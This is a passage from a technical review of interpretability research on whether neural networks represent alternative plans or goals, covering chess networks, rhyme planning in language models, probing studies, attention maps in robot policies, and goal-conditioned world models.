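where *p* is the probability the network gives that move. Replacing the activations on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

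Each of these puzzles has only one winning first move, so the results show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for positions with two good first moves. The network had to give each move a probability of at least 30% and be confident about how play would continue after either. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the criteria.

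In puzzles with two lines of play, A and B, disrupting the square where B's third move would land often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. We would expect this if the network looked ahead along both lines and compared them. An attention head that passes information from the third move back to the first seemed to do so separately for each line. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and Cruz analysed small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

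Cruz deliberately chose positions where the network was undecided. Its final output still gave both moves a substantial probability, so the network had not rejected either line. These puzzles are evidence about alternatives before the network commits to one.

### A winning line that the network turns down

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied lines that the network rejects. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at some intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles".

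The network still represents the winning line in forgotten puzzles, so the name "forgotten" is a little misleading. Probes decoded the line's third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The representation also affected the output. A single attention link carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and in 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting it had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in the same attention head.

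The network seems to reject the winning move because of a general preference for safe play. Many of the solutions require sacrificing a piece. With its activations adjusted to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is the best evidence from these games that a network can represent a plan it doesn't follow, but the rejection comes very late. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, which left only the final feed-forward stage for the rejected plan to fade. A DRC, by contrast, keeps computing for many steps after it settles on a path. The researchers also selected puzzles where the network had preferred the winning move at some point, so an ordinary bad move may not leave such a clear trace.

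### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

Language models produce one token at a time, but they can prepare for a word well before they write it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute, made of features that often correspond to a single word or idea.

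In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Either word would have met the goal of rhyming. To test whether these features affected the output, the researchers suppressed both and activated a feature for "green" instead. This changed the probabilities for the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the substitute model used to analyze it may have lacked the right features.

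The "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active while the model wrote the rest of the line. But the model is a transformer, so it can still attend to the line break when writing later tokens, and "habit" remains available there after the model has begun to write towards "rabbit". An experimenter could test whether the model ever uses the "habit" feature by letting the model write half the line and then adding words that rule out "rabbit". If the model switched to "habit", and did so less often when the experimenter erased "habit" at the line break, this would show that the model had kept a usable alternative.

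Researchers have since looked for similar plans in models with public weights, and their results conflict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes predict the coming rhyme best from the last word of the first line and the line break, and that the signal at the line break appears only in larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, and the larger Qwen3 models they tested (8 to 14 billion parameters) switched to the new rhyme.

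However, the models did not seem to use the middle of the line to prepare for the new rhyme. Under the same intervention, they were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original middle as after one they had written for that rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) argues that evidence of planning should include this kind of preparation as well as an early representation of the target.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan at the line break in the open models it tested. When the researchers activated a feature for a rhyming word, the word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them, and the rhyme never changed. The feature made the model write the word immediately instead of at the end of the line. This method can detect a plan only if the plan involves features that also make the model write the word, so it could miss a plan in another form.

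The disagreement is mostly about whether a model has a target word at all. None of these results from open models shows how many candidates a model holds, or what happens to the ones it doesn't use.

### Probing for the path not taken

Path-finding puzzles make it easier to define the alternatives. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), gave models puzzles with two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, none of which overlapped. They then estimated how much information the model's activations before its answer contained about the correct path it did not use and about the decoy, and calculated the ratio

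I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy).

A ratio above one suggests that the model distinguishes a real alternative from a false one. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a higher ratio than one trained to predict only the next token, and it also solved the puzzles more reliably. The decoy is a useful control, but the measurement comes before the model answers. To test whether the model keeps representing the alternative, researchers would have to repeat the measurement as it writes out its chosen path.

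A probe can also appear to detect a representation of a rejected plan when it is only identifying the plan by elimination. If there are two candidates and the model's choice can be decoded from the activations, so can the alternative. Sion (2026) encountered this problem in *Before the Choice* after a preregistered test had failed. In that test, a probe for the unchosen path had a paired accuracy of 2.0%, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%.

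Sion then designed pairs of puzzles to rule out elimination. In both puzzles of a pair, the model chose A, and the other candidates were B and C. The unchosen path continued through B in one puzzle and through C in the other, but the activations that identified B and C as candidates were the same. A decoder given only those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer both times, so it could be right at most once per pair. Accuracy reliably above 50% would therefore have to come from how the model processed the rules that differed between the puzzles.

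The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model had no representation of the unchosen path, since the probe may have been applied in the wrong place or lacked the power to detect one. A positive result would also have needed careful interpretation, because a model can process a changed rule without following the path it affects.

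### Alternative goals in a maze

Networks may treat rival goals differently from rival routes. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the network went by editing those channels.

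This intervention differs from the one in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the goal. It also suggests testing focus directly by comparing the cheese channels in mazes where the network goes for the cheese with the same channels in mazes where it goes for the corner. If the channels marked the cheese equally well in both, the network would be representing a goal it wasn't pursuing. The test would be more informative about memory if the cheese disappeared from view after the first few moves.

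The experimenter would also have to know when the network had committed to one goal. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a related signal in a network that generates routes, some of which end when they reach the goal while others pass through it and continue. A single direction in the activations distinguished the two cases with 83.6% accuracy, and pushing the activations along it at the end of a route reduced the average probability of stopping from 62% to 0.2%. That direction concerns whether to stop at a goal, not which goal to pursue, so an experimenter studying the cheese and the corner would need to find a separate signal for the choice between them.

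## Attention, and agents built to model only what the goal needs

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each fact of interest, but a transformer computes its attention weights as it runs. They can lay these weights over a camera image to show which parts of the scene the network is drawing on. In a robot's network, the brightest part is often the object that the instruction names. A low weight on another object is weak evidence that the network isn't tracking it, even though the image looks like direct evidence of focus.

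### A weighted lookup

An attention head compares the token it is updating with each of the others and gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of j).

Each token also supplies a value, the information it has to offer, and the head's output is the weighted sum

Σ (weight of i) × (value of i).

Suppose the agent in the room has picked up the key and is walking to the door. An attention head that feeds into its next action gives the door a score of 3, the box 1 and the wall 0. The attention weights are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so an attention map would show a bright door and little else. Real values are long lists of numbers, but suppose the door's value is just 1, the box's is 10 and the wall's is 0. The door contributes 0.84 to the output and the box contributes 1.1. The box has the larger effect, although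 its weight is less than a seventh of the door's.

Even an attention weight of zero on the box doesn't rule out an effect. In an earlier layer, the door's token might have attended to the box and added half of the box's value to its own. A later head that put all its weight on the door would then also pick up information about the box. The token being updated also keeps information from earlier layers, so if one head copies the box's position into it in layer 3, no later head has to attend to the box again. Averaging across heads can hide that head's contribution. If one head out of 32 attends only to the box and the others give it no weight, the average weight on the box is about 3%.

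Memory also makes it harder to tell what an agent is tracking from its attention. Mott and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play video games through an attention mechanism, which produced maps that people could easily read. Each map shows what the agent is using at that moment. If the agent stops attending to the box, it may no longer be tracking it, or it may already remember where the box is.

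A high attention weight is also ambiguous. The head may be copying the box's colour but not its position, or a later stage may cancel the information. The recurrent networks trained on motion and colour similarly cancelled a feature that had entered at full strength.

### Attention in two learned simulators

Researchers can check an attention map by altering a token and measuring how much the output changes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this with IRIS, a transformer that learns to simulate Atari games so that agents can practise inside the simulation. IRIS compresses each frame into a four-by-four grid of tokens and predicts the tokens of the next frame. Zhang also probed DIAMOND, a diffusion-based simulator, but analysed attention only in IRIS.

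The 40 attention heads in IRIS were fairly selective. The entropy of their weights, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention, ranged from 1.0 to 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.83. This is similar to the entropy of a head that attends equally to three to six of about 17 tokens. The four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen.

Zhang then replaced each token in turn with zeros, an average token or a random one. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the tokens ranked in nearly the same order of importance under all three replacements. Replacing the most important token, which covered the score and some of the bricks, changed about half of the tokens that IRIS predicted.

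The score has no bearing on where to move the paddle, but IRIS has to predict the whole screen, including the score. A linear probe recovered the score almost perfectly from both simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. It did just as well on raw pixels, so this reveals little about what the simulators had learned. The ball's horizontal position is more informative because a linear probe could not recover it from raw pixels, but explained 85% of its variation from IRIS's activations and 81% from DIAMOND's. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe failed again, while a nonlinear probe explained 91%.

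To test whether IRIS used these representations, Zhang pushed its activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is limited evidence, because Zhang did not report a comparison with random directions and measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved where the edit implied. Neither simulator received a goal, so these results can't show whether selection changes with the goal.

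### Robots whose instructions change

*APT* (2026) describes a robot model that received the same scene with four instructions, each naming a different object. In the examples shown, the model's attention was more concentrated around the named object than before the model learned to control a robot. *LatBot* (2025) reports that its model attended more strongly to the target when distracting objects were present. However, for each picture, the researchers chose the most concentrated map from all the model's layers and heads, so another head could have been attending to the distractors.

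*WorldGuide* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that visual distractions hardly affect its model. Its evidence is that the model gave little attention to wall tiles, countertops and background clutter. Changing the background and checking whether the robot's movements change would test this more directly. Even if the conclusion is right, background clutter is irrelevant to every instruction, so ignoring it doesn't show whether the model focuses on what the current instruction needs or only filters out noise.

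*VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a model's attention during a task with two subgoals, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. The model attended first to the stove and later to the pot. The task required both objects, so this shows that attention shifted between successive steps, not that the model ignored an alternative. The image also changed during the task. High-attention regions matched the robot and object together better than they matched the object alone, so some of the attention may have followed the arm from the stove to the pot.

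*DeRail* (2026) avoids that problem by freezing the image partway through a task and changing only the instruction. In two examples, the attention of the model OpenVLA-OFT stayed on the gripper and the old target. The researchers also found that its attention responded less to a new instruction partway through a task than at the start. Their attention maps averaged all the heads in the last layer, so they could have missed a head that attended to the new target.

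Other results in the paper suggest that a model can register a new instruction without acting on it. In another model, π0.5, differences between instructions remained throughout the part that processes language but became much weaker in the part that generates movements. The researchers amplified what was left by having the model generate one movement under the new instruction and another under an instruction that might be interfering, such as the old one, and then exaggerating the difference between the two movements.

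Suppose the new instruction produces a movement of 8 millimetres towards the old target and 2 towards the new one, while the old instruction produces 10 and 0. Subtracting the old movement from the new one gives −2 and +2. Adding four times this difference to the new movement gives 0 and 10, which takes the arm straight towards the new target. In one simulation, where the instruction changed between steps 15 and 21, this kind of correction raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6%. The new goal was evidently already affecting the model's output, but often too weakly to redirect the arm.

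These failures matter for any test of focus that changes the goal midway. In a second simulation, π0.5 succeeded 90% of the time without the correction when the instruction changed after 10 steps, but only 34% when it changed after 25. The robot could see the new target throughout, so it didn't need to remember where the target was. The researchers suggest that the image prompted the old behaviour, because in the training demonstrations a gripper close to an object nearly always went on to grasp it.

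In the robot study by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 attended to a moved object but usually reached for its old location. The share of attention from the object's name to the new location rose from 0% to 30%, while two other robot models showed no shift. Attention can therefore change without a matching change in behaviour, and vice versa, and neither shows whether a network still encodes the position of an object it isn't attending to.

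### A planner that considers a few objects at a time

Researchers can make selection easier to interpret by building it into the agent. In 2021, one group did this in a planning agent for grid worlds. The agent encodes every square as an object with features and a position. For each action it considers, learned queries select a few of these objects, eight in most of the comparisons. The transition model receives only the selected objects and predicts what will happen to them, and the agent updates its description of the whole grid with the result.

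The selection keeps only the highest attention weights, sets the rest to zero and rescales what is left. In the earlier example, keeping two objects would change the weights for the door, box and wall from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.88, 0.12 and 0. The wall would contribute nothing to the selection, whereas ordinary attention gives every object at least a small weight.

The researchers compared this agent with one that had no bottleneck. In unfamiliar grids, agents with a bottleneck reached their goals more often at every size tested, from 2 to 16 objects, and those with 4 or 8 did best. Their success also fell more slowly when the grids grew from six squares across to ten. In familiar grids, an agent that didn't plan chose its actions at least as well, so the advantage was in handling new layouts.

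This shows that designers can build selection into an agent and that it can help, but not that ordinary training produces it. The comparison suggests that ordinary training did not produce it in this agent, because adding the bottleneck should have made little difference if the version without one had already learned the same selection.

The selection also differs from focus because it depends on the action the agent is imagining, not on the option it is pursuing. An agent like this could include the box in its prediction whenever it imagined pushing the box, even on the way to the key. The bottleneck limits what goes into each prediction, as the partial transition models discussed earlier do, but leaves the rest of the grid in the agent's state representation.

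### A mask for each task

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, restricted the state that the policy receives. They started from Dreamer-V3, which compresses images into a list of numbers, s, and learns to predict how s will change. For each task, they added a learned mask, m, which multiplies each number in s by a weight between 0 and 1. The policy receives only the masked state, m ⊙ s.

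Two scores shape the mask. The sufficiency score is the expected value of

Σ log p(reward | m ⊙ s, action),

which is high if the masked state predicts the rewards well. The minimality score is

I(m ⊙ s; task) − λ‖m‖₁,

where I is the mutual information between the masked state and a description of the task. The second term adds up the weights in the mask and penalises the total. Together, the scores favour a mask that lets through whatever is needed to predict reward and as little else as possible.

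Feng and colleagues also define an ideal mask, which would keep the variables that directly affect the reward and those that affect these variables one step earlier. In the room, the reward depends on whether the agent is outside. Whether it can step outside depends on where it is standing, whether it has the key and whether the box is on the plate. The ideal mask for "get out" therefore keeps the key and the box and drops only the wall colour. Because the mask is defined for the task and not for each option, the policy would still receive the box's position while the agent fetched the key.

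In a simulated block-stacking task, linear probes recovered the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper from the learned representation, but not the objects' sizes or whether the gripper was open or closed. A robot needs to know whether its gripper is open to grasp anything. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning such a fine detail with their method, so a selective representation can omit a relevant variable.

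The resulting agents learned faster than the alternatives on most tasks. The exception was a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, where an agent called TD-MPC2 did better. On new tasks, including ones that recombined familiar objects and skills, the agents often performed about 90% as well as an agent with direct access to the true state. When Feng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the mask hurt performance on the new tasks more than removing either of the other two terms in the scores. Performance also fell when they replaced the system's way of exploring or put the training tasks in random order, so the mask explains only part of the result.

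The unmasked state s still contains the information that the mask removes. Dreamer-V3 is trained to reconstruct the whole image from s, which encourages s to include the box and even the wall colour. If the experimenters probed only the masked state, they might conclude that the agent had stopped tracking something that was still in s.

### A "task-centric" model without a task

Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, describe a model called TC-WM, short for "task-centric world model". They use "task-centric" to mean tied to the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles and gripper position. The name could be misleading here, because the model learns from recordings without rewards and its representation doesn't depend on a particular goal.

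The model starts with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. A linear layer compresses these features, along with the body measurements, into a smaller state z. The training loss has four parts:

L = L(next z) + L(next body state) + λ₁L(alignment) + λ₂L(reconstruction).

The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The alignment term applies to one part of z and makes that part more similar to the body state recorded at the same moment than to body states from other moments. The reconstruction term requires z to retain enough information to rebuild the features it came from.

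Fu and colleagues compared TC-WM with four other models, including DINO-WM, which predicts the full set of DINOv2 features. TC-WM was the only model to beat DINO-WM on all three robot-arm tasks. It was also more robust to image noise, which reduced the quality of its predicted images by 2.5% on a cube-lifting task, compared with 4.8% for DINO-WM.

However, the model still benefited from retaining general visual information. When the researchers removed one term at a time in the lifting task, planning suffered most without reconstruction, the term that makes the model retain this information. Without it, z collapsed into a state that was easy to predict but of little use. The model also did not separate the body neatly from everything else. The part of z aligned with the body explained 59% of the variation in the body measurements, while the rest of z, which was three times as large, explained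 68%.

In the room, TC-WM would tie part of its state to the agent's position. The factors favoring a representation of the box would be the same whichever exit the agent was heading for.

### What happens when the goal changes

A model trained on one goal may not work well for another. Feng and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks, but the agents could learn a new policy for each one. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They trained world models on recordings from one task, then had a planner use the same models, without further training, to pursue different goals. The recordings contained all the positions and actions the new goals required, but rarely or never in the required combinations.

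In Push-T, one of the original tasks, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. The new goals were to reach a corner without touching the block, to lay the block across the marked position to form a plus sign, and to push the block away from the marked position. In another original task, a robot arm inserts a peg into a slot. The table shows how often planning succeeded with three models that learned from images and one that received the true positions and angles.

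| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block into place (original) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Form a plus sign | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Insert the peg (original) | 26.7% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
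| Move around the slot without touching the peg | 28.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% | 92.0% |
| Pull the peg out | 6.0% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 16.7% |

Nam and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the physics of contact. The model that received the true state did at least as well as before on new goals that involved no contact with objects, but worse on all those that did. Its one-step prediction error was 476 times as large when the goal was to form a plus sign as in the original pushing task. Since this model had every relevant variable, it failed because it had not learned well enough how the variables interact.

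The image-based models also had problems with perception. Familiar positions can combine to form an unfamiliar picture, and the network may then misjudge where things are. This could explain why LeWorldModel and DINO-WM often failed to avoid the block, while the model given the true state always succeeded. But perception doesn't explain all the failures. In a navigation task where only the agent's position varied, the new goal produced no unfamiliar pictures and prediction errors mostly fell, yet planning became less successful with three of the five image-based models. The researchers suggest that the learned representations distorted differences between states that the planner relied on.

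The models had also learned to neglect the agent's actions in some situations. In the Push-T recordings, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict the next state correctly in training without taking the action into account:

predicted next state = T(s, π(s)), whatever action the planner proposes,

where T gives the true outcome and π(s) is what the expert would have done in state s. To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, substituted different actions and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the experts' goal had strongly constrained their behaviour. In the room, a model trained only on recordings of agents pushing the box to the plate might predict that the box will slide towards the plate even when the agent walks away from it.

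AnyGoal therefore measures how much performance suffers from learning on a narrow range of behaviour, not from dropping a variable while another option is active. Nam and colleagues did not test TC-WM or the masked model. The closest comparison is between LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model, which share a basic architecture, but the second has an extra training objective that encourages it to represent what the agent's actions can change. The Sensorimotor World Model matched or beat its original success rate on every new goal without contact, whereas LeWorldModel often did much worse. But its success rate fell further than LeWorldModel's on both new block-pushing goals. A selective training objective can apparently help with some changes of goal and not with others.

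The researchers also describe a kind of selection that should help when goals change. How the box moves depends on where the agent and the box are and whether the agent pushes, but not on the key or the wall colour. A model that had learned this could predict the result of a push even with the box and key in an arrangement it had never seen. But to use the model, the agent would still need to know where the box was.
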